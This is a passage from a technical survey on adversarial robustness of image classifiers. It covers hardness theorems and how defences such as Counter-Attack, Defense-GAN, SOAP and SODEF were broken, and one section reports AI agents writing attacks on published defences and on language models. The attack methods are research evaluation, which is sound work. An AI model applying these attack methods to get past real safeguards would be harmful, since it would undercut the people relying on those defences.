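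An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature. If changing 10 bits of x fools h and signatures are 300 bits long, this attacker needs to change at most 310 bits. So adversarial examples exist at a budget of 310 bits, but a realistic attacker cannot find them even with a budget of 1,000, except on inputs that h already gets wrong. The proof turns any successful attacker into a forger by signing x, running the attacker on the result, and reading off a valid signature on a different message.

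Publishing the classifier does not weaken it, since it contains no secret. Only whoever creates the inputs needs the signing key.

In this example, a better classifier for the same task might resist even an unlimited attacker. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues start from a problem for which, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a robust classifier. After they add signatures, any classifier learned in polynomial time is still vulnerable to unlimited attackers, but a computationally robust classifier exists. They also construct a two-label task in which the classifier must always answer. A polynomial-time attacker almost never succeeds there, whereas an unlimited attacker succeeds about half the time, which makes the answers meaningless.

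They also prove a converse. If polynomial-time attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and natural inputs are easy to generate, then it is possible to generate logical formulas that almost certainly have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find. Computational robustness therefore requires problems that are hard on average, for instances drawn at random, and not just in the worst case.

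Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. A photograph doesn't come with a signature that depends on every pixel. A camera could add one, but then the classifier would reject a picture that someone had cropped or compressed, and would accept a validly signed photograph of a road sign with a misleading sticker on it. Checking a signature is also fast, and only the attacker has to solve a hard problem, so the protection doesn't come from difficult optimisation by the defence.

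They suggest there is reason for optimism about more natural tasks because the number of ways to tamper with a high-dimensional input is exponentially large. This is weak evidence on its own. A large number of keys makes encryption secure only because nobody knows a shortcut for finding the right one. If the two-well example had as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, random guessing would be hopeless, but an attacker who could compare the depths of the two wells would still succeed in a single gradient step.

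### Tasks where hardness cannot help

For some tasks, an efficient attack always exists. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove this for inputs whose n coordinates are independent and an attacker who may change a few coordinates by any amount. If a classifier errs on some constant share of natural inputs, such as one in a thousand, a polynomial-time attacker can make it err on nearly all inputs by changing only about √n coordinates. The attacker needs to query the classifier and the true labels and to draw natural inputs, but does not need to see inside the classifier.

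A simple case shows where the √n comes from. Let the input be n = 10,000 fair coin flips, and let the classifier be wrong whenever more than 5,116 of them are heads, which happens about 1% of the time. The number of heads has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50. In 99% of cases, turning about 230 tails into heads, or 2.3% of the coordinates, is therefore enough to cause an error.

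Mathematicians already knew that when inputs have n independent coordinates, almost every input is within about √n coordinate changes of any set that has constant probability. If a classifier's errors form such a set, adversarial examples must exist, but the result does not show how to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give an efficient search, adapted from a method for biasing coin-tossing protocols, in which many parties try to agree on a random bit and an attacker corrupts a small share of them. The search works against any defence that makes a constant share of errors on inputs with independent coordinates, however complex the defence is internally.

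The result does not contradict the signature construction, where the coordinates are far from independent because σ depends on all of x. Neither theorem settles the question for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent too, and most image evaluations limit the change to each pixel or the total length of the perturbation, which the result does not cover.

The attacker also has no hard problem to solve when the classifier is simple. If a linear classifier decides by the sign of w · x, the best attack under an ℓ∞ budget ε moves every coordinate by ε according to the sign of its weight, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. If this does not change the label, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, extend this to classifiers that use the sign of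 a degree-2 polynomial. Their polynomial-time algorithm either finds an adversarial example within a slightly larger budget, γε, or certifies that none exists within ε. The factor γ grows only like √(log n). They note that the algorithm needs the larger budget because such maximisation problems are usually NP-hard.

### How hard it is to attack a network, or to train a robust one

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the question of whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution is in NP because a filled-in grid is easy to check, even when it's hard to find. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every question in NP, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

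Problems in the class Σ₂ᴾ involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, like a first move that wins however the opponent responds. A computer that answered every NP question instantly would still have to search for the first move. Researchers conjecture that some problems in Σ₂ᴾ are harder than any in NP.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, place both attack and defence in these classes. They study networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, x), one of the most common components in deep learning, with inputs of limited numerical precision. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget of a given input. The question is in NP because a proposed adversarial example can be checked by running the network on it and looking at the label. It is as hard as any NP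 question because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1. One can build a network from any formula so that the label changes only when the perturbation sets the variables to values that satisfy the formula, so finding an adversarial example means solving the formula.

Making a network robust through training is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single input. The problem is to decide whether any permitted weights give every input in the ball around the original input the same label as the original. The weights must be restricted because a network with all its weights at zero gives every input the same label and is trivially robust.

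In the worst case, training a robust network is harder than attacking one. Marro and Lombardi suggest this is why attackers keep breaking new defences. The explanation is plausible because the defender must rule out every perturbation, while the attacker needs only one that works. But their proofs use networks chosen to encode hard formulas, and don't show whether training would produce such networks.

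A related theorem gives a reason why optimising for each input might help a defender. Attacking a classifier that runs in polynomial time is always in NP. If running the classifier involves solving NP-hard problems, attacking it can be as hard as Σ₂ᴾ, but never more than one level above the classifier in the polynomial hierarchy. A defence that finds the exact minimiser of an NP-hard inner problem could therefore be harder to attack than any ordinary network. This does not apply to a solver that runs for a fixed number of steps, because the whole system then runs in polynomial time.

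### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi show that this possibility is real with a proof-of-concept defence called Counter-Attack. It works on top of an ordinary classifier f, the static model, and attacks every input it receives. Its inner problem is to find the nearest point with a different label:

z⋆(x) ∈ argmin_z ‖z − x‖ₚ subject to f(z) ≠ f(x).

If this point is more than ε away, Counter-Attack answers f(x). Otherwise it flags the input, and the system rejects it or passes it to a slower but more reliable judge, such as a person. The inner problem is non-convex because the region with a different label can have any shape. Only the distance to z⋆ matters for the answer, so Counter-Attack belongs with the defences that use the optimal value.

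If the search is exact, no attack within ε can change the label without being flagged. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Counter-Attack searches for a differently labelled point within ε of x′. The original x is such a point, so Counter-Attack flags x′. The argument uses only the symmetry of distance, so it holds for any classifier, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

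The theorem as printed covers attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε, which cannot be right. Let f label positive numbers A and all others B, and let ε = 1. The input 1.5 is more than 1 from the boundary, so Counter-Attack labels it A. An attack with a radius of 3 can move it to −1.5, which Counter-Attack labels B without flagging it, because −1.5 is also more than 1 from the boundary. Marro and Lombardi require a radius of at most ε both in their explanation of the theorem and in the summary in their introduction.

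A similar argument gives a stronger guarantee for a clean input that Counter-Attack does not flag. Every point within ε of that input shares its label, and every point within ε of an unflagged adversarial example has the wrong label. If the two inputs were at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would need both labels. So the attacker needs a perturbation longer than 2ε (apart from rounding, if the inputs lie on a grid of pixel values).

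The guarantee for one norm also carries over to others. If the search uses ℓ₂ distance and radius ε, it also rules out ℓ∞ attacks up to ε/√n, where n is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so this bound is about ε/55.

To fool Counter-Attack with a budget ε′ larger than ε, an attacker must find a point x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε′, f(x′) is a wrong label, and f(x″) = f(x′) for every x″ within ε of x′.

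The attacker has to find a point deep inside the wrong region, not just across the decision boundary. Checking whether a candidate is deep enough means ruling out every differently labelled point around it. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a point exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard, which reverses the attacker's usual advantage. They still expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε, because the attacker can then go well past the boundary.

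Counter-Attack avoids wrong answers by refusing to answer, and an attacker can force it to refuse. If a differently labelled point lies within 2ε of x, the attacker can move x halfway towards it. The midpoint is within ε of both points and its label differs from at least one of theirs, so Counter-Attack flags it. The share of inputs that the system is guaranteed to label correctly under attack is therefore the static model's robust accuracy at 2ε, which can't be higher than the static model's robust accuracy alone at ε.

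Even without an attacker, Counter-Attack flags more images when the static model is less robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists from the RobustBench leaderboard loses about 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. With that ε, Counter-Attack would flag at least the 18% of clean images that account for the loss, and almost every image if the static model had no defence. For this reason, Marro and Lombardi present Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training.

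### Worst cases and ordinary images

The main objection to counting such theorems as evidence of robustness is that ordinary, undefended ReLU networks are also NP-hard to attack, yet PGD fools them in seconds. If the usual conjectures hold, NP-completeness implies that some combinations of network and input are hard to attack, but these may not include networks trained on photographs.

Marro and Lombardi's own experiments provide the evidence. They trained small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For more than 2,200 test images from each dataset, they used an exact solver to find the true distance to the decision boundary, then compared it with the smallest successful perturbation found by any of seven heuristic attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and simple random noise. The table shows the results, averaged over three network designs and three kinds of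 training.

| Dataset | Attack settings | Average excess over the true distance | Images with a gap below 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Strong | 4.09% | 80% |
| MNIST | Faster | 4.65% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 2.21% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faster | 2.04% | 99% |

If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.100, an excess of 4.65% means the attacks find one at about 0.105. The faster attacks took about eight hours in total on a single desktop computer, while the strong attacks and the exact solver together took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. Solving the problem exactly therefore took a lot of computation, as the theorem would suggest, but approximate solutions took little and were nearly as good for an attacker.

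However, Marro and Lombardi left out of the comparison the cases in which the exact solver could not prove that its answer was optimal, which made up 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. These may well include any instances that are also hard for heuristic attacks. The networks were also small and, by current standards, inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, even those with standard training classified only 48% to 56% of clean images correctly. Still, the results show that a worst-case theorem can hold even when almost every attack of practical interest is easy.

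Cryptographers need more than NP-hardness. They need problems that are hard for nearly every key drawn at random, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to guess. The signature construction meets this requirement, since forging a signature is hard for almost every pair of keys. Nobody has shown that fooling Counter-Attack, or solving the inner problems of purifiers, is similarly hard for nearly all natural images.

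Cryptography also gives a key to the honest user, who therefore never has to search. Counter-Attack has no equivalent of the key and has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input. Exact solvers slow down so much on larger and deeper networks that Marro and Lombardi used small ones. For a realistic network, the defender would have to use a heuristic search, and the symmetry argument would no longer hold. The original image x still lies within ε of x′, but the search may fail to find it or any other differently labelled point, in which case x′ is not flagged.

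An inexact solver can still give some guarantees. If a heuristic search finds a differently labelled point within ε of an input, the classifier is vulnerable there and the flag is justified. If the search finds no such point, one may still exist. A solver that computes a lower bound on the distance to the nearest such point flags every vulnerable input, but may also flag safe ones. It therefore keeps the guarantee against attacks within ε, with more refusals.

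Because the heuristic distances were close to the true ones, Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for the difference. A defender could, for instance, flag anything that appears to lie within 1.05ε of the boundary. The correction is reasonable for ordinary images, but the experiments measured the error only on test images. An attacker would choose x′ so that the search performs badly there, for example at a point where the classifier is so confident that its gradients are close to zero. Masked gradients would then help the attacker, because the defender's own gradient attack would fail. Tramèr and colleagues had already used adversarial examples to evade a different detector that ran an attack on every input.

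### Computation after the input arrives

Recent theory compares defences that publish a fixed model with defences that keep computing after receiving the input. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) drop the perturbation budget, so the attacker can send any input, but they also let the defender flag inputs. A successful attack must cause many wrong answers without triggering noticeably more flags than natural inputs do.

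For classification, they prove that any task learnable with modest resources has an attack of size S that fools every defender smaller than about √S, a defence of size S that withstands every attacker smaller than about √S, or both. Size here means the amount of computation. The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between all small attackers and all small defenders, in which each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a short list of programs. If the game favours the attackers, their list is the attack. If it favours the defenders, the defender publishes a trained model and flags some of the inputs on which the defenders' list raises a flag or disagrees with the model.

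The defence in this theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than cryptography, where the honest party does far less computation than the attacker. If we ignore constant factors, a defender who performs 10¹⁸ operations gets a guarantee only against attackers who perform fewer than about 10⁹, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Hardness can also help the attacker. Gluch and colleagues describe a task whose natural inputs contain a public encryption key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a classifier can read from the unencrypted copy. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another, chosen independently, next to it. A defender who cannot decrypt then gets the label wrong half the time and cannot detect the attack. Gluch and colleagues can turn any classification task into one that has such an attack by adding encrypted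 bits to the inputs in a similar way. In the signature construction, by contrast, the extra data protected the classifier.

Their most encouraging result for defenders concerns generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. They construct a task from a long computation whose steps must be done in order. Each question gives the state after ℓ steps, and any state at least √ℓ steps later is a valid answer. A published model with limited running time can use only the steps its developers computed during training. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails. Encryption hides how far along the computation each question is, so the model cannot detect the question that defeats it. A defender allowed to compute after the question arrives can continue the computation, even on encrypted data, and give a valid answer.

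Under several cryptographic assumptions, no defence that publishes a fixed model within the stated limits can withstand this attack, but the defence that computes after the attack can. The attacker may use far more computation than the defender uses to answer, so the defender's success does not come from using more computation than the attacker at that stage. Gluch and colleagues call their model the formal counterpart of purification and similar defences.

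The comparison is loose because computation in the constructed task provides information that no permitted model could have stored, whereas a purifier works with the input and a network trained in advance. The advantage over published models also depends on the limit on their running time, since a larger limit would let the defender publish the whole procedure. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether classification tasks can escape the attack-or-defence result in the same way when the gap in resources is smaller. Extra computation also helps only if the task has structure it can use. In the different setting of models with a hidden backdoor, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives a family of unstructured tasks for which repairing the model is no more efficient than learning the task again from examples.

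### The falling cost of designing an attack

Published image defences have no proof of this kind. Many of them took a lot of expert time to break, because someone had to read the code, work out why the gradients failed and write an attack for that particular system. Once written, the attack might run in minutes. The theorems are about computing time rather than expert time, and AI systems have begun to reduce the expert time needed.

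In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to write attacks on 51 real implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of its value on clean images, within standard perturbation budgets such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. In the version published at the ICML conference later that year, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real implementations and the newer Opus 4 broke 30%, and much stronger models have appeared since.

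Obfuscated gradients were one of the main obstacles for the early agents. The best agent in the first version got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. When the resulting gradients did not lead towards adversarial examples, it never correctly identified the fix. No agent could attack any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The outdated library made those defences harder to attack in some sense, but that difficulty is not a form of robustness.

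Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack on their benchmark does not definitively break a defence, because they may have run the defence with poor settings or in a simplified form. The 2026 evidence concerns language models, not image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents that repeatedly revised their own attack code outperformed more than 30 existing white-box methods.

A defence that is safe only because nobody has bothered to write the right attack loses that protection when an agent can write one for a few dollars. The signature construction would keep its protection, because even a cleverer attacker would have to forge a signature. Anyone who counts the difficulty of an attack as robustness therefore has to specify whether the difficulty lies in designing the attack or running it, and a failed PGD run does not measure either.

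## Whether an imperfect solver protects: the Defense-GAN case

Counter-Attack loses its guarantee if its solver doesn't find the exact minimiser. With Defense-GAN, an inexact solver seemed to help the defender. In 2018, an attack that would have defeated an exact projection failed against the actual system, and a second attack succeeded less than half the time. In 2019, researchers reduced the system's accuracy to 3% by treating the solver's error as random noise.

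### Why the developers expected attacks to be hard

Defense-GAN's generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To classify an image, the solver starts from 10 random codes and takes 200 gradient descent steps from each to bring the generated image closer to the input. The classifier then receives the closest of the 10 resulting images. This takes about two-thirds of a second on the graphics card that Samangouei and colleagues used.

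Samangouei and colleagues support the design with a result about clean images. Under ideal training, the generator's images follow the same distribution as the data, and the average distance from a natural image to the nearest one the generator can produce shrinks to zero. Projection should then leave clean images almost unchanged. The result does not cover adversarial images, so they test by experiment their hypothesis that projection removes perturbations.

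Defense-GAN also gives a separate reason to expect white-box attacks to be hard. To get the gradient, an attacker has to unroll the solver and apply the chain rule through all 200 steps, which, according to the paper, becomes prohibitive as the number of steps grows. The paper supports this by comparing solvers of different lengths on images of digits. Without the defence, one classifier labels 99.7% of clean images correctly. Under a one-step white-box attack, the same classifier scored 98.8% behind a 200-step solver and 94.7% behind a 25-step solver. The paper concludes that more steps make the defence more robust to gradient attacks.

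However, a 25-step solver also reconstructs clean images badly. With another classifier, accuracy on clean images was 92.7% after 25 steps and 98.6% after 200. This difference is larger than the gap under attack, so the comparison may show only that more steps give better reconstructions.

Attackers with less information also did better than white-box attackers. In a transfer attack, Samangouei and colleagues trained a substitute network on the defence's answers and computed a one-step perturbation on the substitute. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, this attack reduced accuracy on digits to between 88% and 94%, depending on the networks, while the one-step white-box attack left it between 96% and 99%. A white-box attacker can also run the transfer attack, so the white-box figures overestimate the defence's robustness.

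A stronger attack unrolled the solver inside an iterative search of 100 steps, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues report that it fooled the most vulnerable model on 30% of inputs and the strongest on under 5%. On digits alone, Samangouei and colleagues report a highest error rate of 8.4% for this attack. With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so a search that fails on most images has missed attacks that exist. Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling breaks the gradients. Randomness does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because the attackers knew the solver's random starting codes, and withholding them made little difference.

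### More steps and more restarts

Samangouei and colleagues also varied the solver's settings under the transfer attack. The table gives some of their results on digits.

| Steps from each start | Random starts | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
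| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

When the number of steps increases from 400 to 1,600, accuracy rises on clean images but falls by 2.5 points under attack. The solver minimises the distance to the attacked image, so with enough steps it starts to reproduce some of the perturbation. Stopping early therefore gives a little protection. On Fashion-MNIST, the results vary too much to show whether the same thing happens.

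Additional restarts improve accuracy both with and without an attack. A solver with one start often ends in a poor local minimum, where the reconstruction may show the wrong digit even without an attack. Stopping slightly short of a good minimum can remove part of a perturbation, but ending in a poor one mostly causes mistakes, so solver error does not protect in general.

### Adversarial examples inside the generator's range

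Athalye and colleagues first considered the case where the projection is exact. They used reparameterisation, which here means searching only among images that the generator can produce. The search started from the code of the clean image's reconstruction and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image.

The search found an adversarial example for every image. An exact projection would leave these examples unchanged, so Athalye and colleagues say the principle behind Defense-GAN has 0% accuracy.

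The average perturbation was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defence. These figures are lengths divided by the number of pixels, 784, and correspond to ℓ₂ norms of about 2.1 and 1.45. (The budget of 0.005 that Athalye and colleagues list for Defense-GAN is in the same unit. It allows a perturbation of length 4, which is much larger than a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per pixel.)

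Adversarial images inside the range were thus 46% further from the originals, but this does not show that an exact projection would give any protection, because part of that distance comes from moving the image onto the range. Suppose that the range is flat and that the clean image lies 1.5 away from it. A perturbation of length 2.1 that ends inside the range then combines a move of 1.5 onto the range with a perpendicular move of 1.5 along it. Only the move along the range changes the projection, so the attacker could leave out the other move and fool an exact projection with a perturbation of length 1.5.

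This attack did not work on the running system. The solver starts from random codes, not from the code that produced the adversarial image, and after 200 steps it returns a slightly different image. Athalye and colleagues found that this difference was often enough to move the image away from the point where the classifier errs. The search for adversarial images had also favoured small perturbations, which tend to end just across the decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label.

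### BPDA on the running system

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real solver with BPDA and a penalty on the length of the perturbation. Accuracy fell to 55%. The successful perturbations had lengths of up to 4, a large change to a digit and enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. In a conference talk, Carlini (2018) suggested Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other researchers, because the attack had broken it "only partially".

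Lin and colleagues also ran BPDA on Defense-GAN, which kept 79% accuracy on digits and 59% on Fashion-MNIST. They trained their own generators and do not state a budget for this attack, so the 79% does not contradict the 55%. Their version of the search inside the generator's range computes gradients through an encoder and the generator instead of through the solver. It left Defense-GAN with 92% accuracy on digits, but it also left the undefended classifier with 72%, so the attack was weak regardless of the solver.

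BPDA works better against generators with longer codes, so code length may explain part of its success. Chen and colleagues point out that the generator in the 2018 attack had a code of 128 numbers.

They also tried an attack that needs no derivative of the solver. It runs the complete defence on 50 noisy copies of the image and estimates a gradient from the changes in the output. The estimate reflects the solver's errors, but each update requires 50 projections instead of one. With the same number of updates, this attack needed larger perturbations than the attack that unrolls the solver's last few steps.

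### A bound that does not depend on the solver

Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, independently proposed almost the same defence and called it Invert and Classify. Their solver usually takes more than 2,000 steps, and the system rejects an input if its reconstruction is η or more away from it. They could not make an unrolled attack work either. They also trained one network to imitate the whole system and another to imitate only the projection, but attacks computed on these networks mostly failed to transfer.

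They then looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Let x be a clean image and x′ an attacked version at most ε away. The solver returns some code ẑ for x and some code ẑ′ for x′. If the system accepts both inputs, each reconstruction is within η of its input, and by the triangle inequality

‖G(ẑ′) − G(ẑ)‖ ≤ ‖G(ẑ′) − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − G(ẑ)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

The two images that reach the classifier therefore always form a pair of nearby images in the generator's range. The attack cannot change the classifier's output by more than the worst such pair does:

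max over z and z′ of ‖f(G(z)) − f(G(z′))‖₂², with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε,

where f gives the probability of each class. (In a 2019 revision, Ilyas and colleagues allow a distance of 2η + 2ε, which also covers two attacked versions of the same image.)

The argument does not assume that ẑ and ẑ′ are minimisers, even local ones. The bound holds however badly the solver performs, as long as the system rejects poor reconstructions. Without the rejection rule, a solver that failed could return an image far from the input. Samangouei and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for detecting attacks, but the accuracies they report for Defense-GAN do not depend on it.

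If the maximum is small, the classifier's output is stable under every attack within the budget. But it is hard to prove that the maximum is small, because the search over pairs is itself non-convex. Gradient ascent can find bad pairs, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. The bound is also loose when clean images reconstruct poorly, since a large η allows pairs of quite different images.

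A large maximum does not amount to a successful attack. The attacker still needs an input that the solver will turn into the bad image G(z′), and Ilyas and colleagues ran into exactly this problem. They searched for pairs of faces that a gender classifier labelled differently, with a root-mean-square difference of at most about 1% of the brightness range. Of the pairs found, 93% met the distance limit, and 57% of those received different labels. Some of the faces were ambiguous even to people. When the complete system processed the images, none of the pairs produced different labels. (A table in the 2019 revision gives the defended classifier 0% accuracy under this attack, presumably on the assumption of an exact projection.)

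Ilyas and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from the solver, but wrote that they "would not hope to base its security on" this noise. Instead, they retrained the classifier on bad pairs so that its output would change more gradually between similar faces. In a new search, the retrained classifier gave different labels to the two faces in 22% of the pairs. This kind of training is meant to make the classifier safe for any code the solver might return.

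### Treating the solver's error as noise

In the 2019 revision, Ilyas and colleagues returned to Defense-GAN with an attack that allows for the solver's error. It searches for a code whose image will still fool the classifier after the solver has moved it a little. In general form, the attacker solves

max over z′ of E_ξ[ L(f(G_ξ(z′)), y) ], with ‖G(z′) − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here ξ is random noise that imitates the solver's error, G_ξ(z′) is the image that reaches the classifier when the solver makes that error, and L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y. In outline, the attack works as follows:

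1. Generate an image from the current code z′.
2. Draw random errors and compute the classifier's loss for each of the resulting images.
3. Average the gradients of these losses and use the average to update z′, keeping the image within the budget.
4. After many updates, give the final image to the real defence, which runs its own solver.

The gradients pass through the generator and the classifier but not the solver. Averaging also works better here than over the random starts in the two-well example, because the simulated noise has the same distribution for every code.

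The noise only has to steer the search away from isolated misclassified images and towards images whose neighbours also get the wrong label. It does not have to match the real errors exactly, because the final test uses the real defence.

The attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 96% to 3% when the solver took 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts, and to 5% with the original 200 steps and 10 starts. Its perturbations were limited to a length of about 4, the same limit as in the BPDA attack that had left accuracy at 55%. So at least 50 of those 55 percentage points were due to the weakness of the BPDA attack, not to the defence.

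Comparing the two solver settings also gives an idea of how much the remaining solver error affected accuracy. Taking a hundred times as many steps from twice as many starts should bring the solver much closer to the exact minimiser, yet accuracy changed by only two points. By contrast, solver error had determined whether the earlier search inside the range always succeeded or failed.

### Protection depends on the budget

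A one-dimensional example shows how solver error can stop one attack and hardly affect another. Suppose each image's code is a single number, and the clean image has code 0. The classifier mislabels codes between 1.0 and 1.1 and all codes above 2. The solver returns the correct code plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

An attacker who assumes an exact projection will choose the nearest wrong label, which is inside the narrow strip. Submitting the image with code 1.05 works only 13% of the time, because the solver usually lands outside the strip. An attacker who averages over the solver's error will prefer a code of 2.5, which works 95% of the time. But if the budget only allows codes up to 1.5, no choice works much more than 13% of the time. In that case the solver's error does protect, and knowing its distribution does not help the attacker.

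The 3% result was obtained at a generous budget, so it does not rule out some protection at smaller ones. <br>

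## Whether optimising at test time adds robustness to the model beneath it

The classifier behind Defense-GAN was unprotected, so any robustness had to come from the projection. Many later defences add optimisation to a classifier that adversarial training has already made robust. If such a defence reaches 60% robust accuracy, we need the static model's robust accuracy to tell how much the optimisation added. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy with and without the optimisation for nine defences published between 2020 and 2022, and also timed them.

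### Nine defences and their static models

The table below lists robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). Its last column lists the time per image as a multiple of the static model's.

| Defence | Reported by its developers | Re-evaluated | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
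| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal by natural supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ATLD+ | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| ADP | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the nine defences kept the accuracy its developers had reported. The first five use a static model that is already robust, and none of them improved on it. The other four improved on their static models, but those models had almost no robustness on their own.

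Croce and colleagues mostly used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and adapted it to each defence. This sometimes took little work, as with closed-loop control, which sets offsets in each layer by optimisation. Its developers thought it too difficult to calculate gradients through that optimisation. Croce and colleagues trained their own copy, which kept 34.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that ignored the defence. They then let the defence compute its offsets, treated these as constants, and differentiated only the final pass through the network. Accuracy fell to 9.5% with 20-step PGD and to 5.6% with APGD.

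### SOAP: following the solver's path

SOAP, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne, relies on the idea that a classifier should give similar scores to two altered copies of the same image. An attack tends to upset this agreement, so the defence searches for a nearby image that restores it:

min over ‖u − x‖∞ ≤ ε_d of ‖f(a₁(u)) − f(a₂(u))‖₂,

where a₁ and a₂ produce the altered copies. The solver takes five steps for each of eleven values of ε_d and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Each input therefore needs about 110 forward and backward passes through the network before the system classifies it.

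The reported 51.0% came from a one-step attack on the static model. The developers gave the resulting images to the full system, so the attack took no account of the purification. BPDA with the identity would take the classifier's gradient at the last image the solver reaches. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over the images u₀, u₁, …, u_T along the solver's path:

(1/(T + 1)) Σₜ ∇L(f(uₜ), y).

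The attack pushes all of these images towards a wrong label, so it depends less on exactly where the solver stops. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%. The earlier attack had used the wrong gradient, and correcting it showed that the defence had almost no robustness of its own.

### Anti-adversaries: a defence that leaves the labels alone

The defence by Alfarra, Pérez and others moves the input so as to make the classifier more confident in the label it already prefers:

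min_u L(f(u), ŷ), where ŷ is the label that f gives to x.

Increasing the confidence in a label doesn't change the label. Apart from rare numerical effects, the defended system therefore gives every input the same label as the static model, so the two have the same adversarial examples.

The defence does change the information available to an attacker. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a score of s and its loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the slope of the loss has size 1/(1 + eˢ). This is 0.12 at s = 2 but only 0.000000002 at s = 20. A defence that raises the score from 2 to 20 therefore almost eliminates the gradient, along with the small changes in confidence that many black-box attacks use.

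The defence's apparent gain in robustness came entirely from gradient masking. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries, both with and without the defence. Croce and colleagues computed perturbations on the static model with APGD, and these reduced accuracy to 63.7%, again with and without the defence.

### SODEF: clean images in a transfer attack

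SODEF passes the classifier's internal features through a layer that follows a differential equation for a fixed time. Its designers trained the layer to make nearby starting points settle at the same stable equilibrium. They tested the system partly with transfer attacks, running AutoAttack on the static model and giving the resulting adversarial examples to SODEF.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. It fails on 53.9% of images against the static model, so more than half of the images transferred to SODEF were unperturbed. In Croce and colleagues' reproduction, SODEF classified 60.9% of the transferred images correctly. They then used APGD to raise the static model's loss on every image and kept even the perturbations that did not fool it. SODEF's accuracy under this attack was 52.2%.

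The same default had inflated the results for HD and for reversal by natural supervision. The evaluators did not need to differentiate through the solver to find the error in any of these cases.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) later did differentiate SODEF. Its developers had used the adjoint method, which computes a gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards from the output. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. When Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through the solver's steps, AutoAttack reduced SODEF's accuracy to 49.3%, more than four points below that of its static model. SODEF therefore has a real weakness, and it had also been poorly tested.

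### ADP: a purifier that adds something

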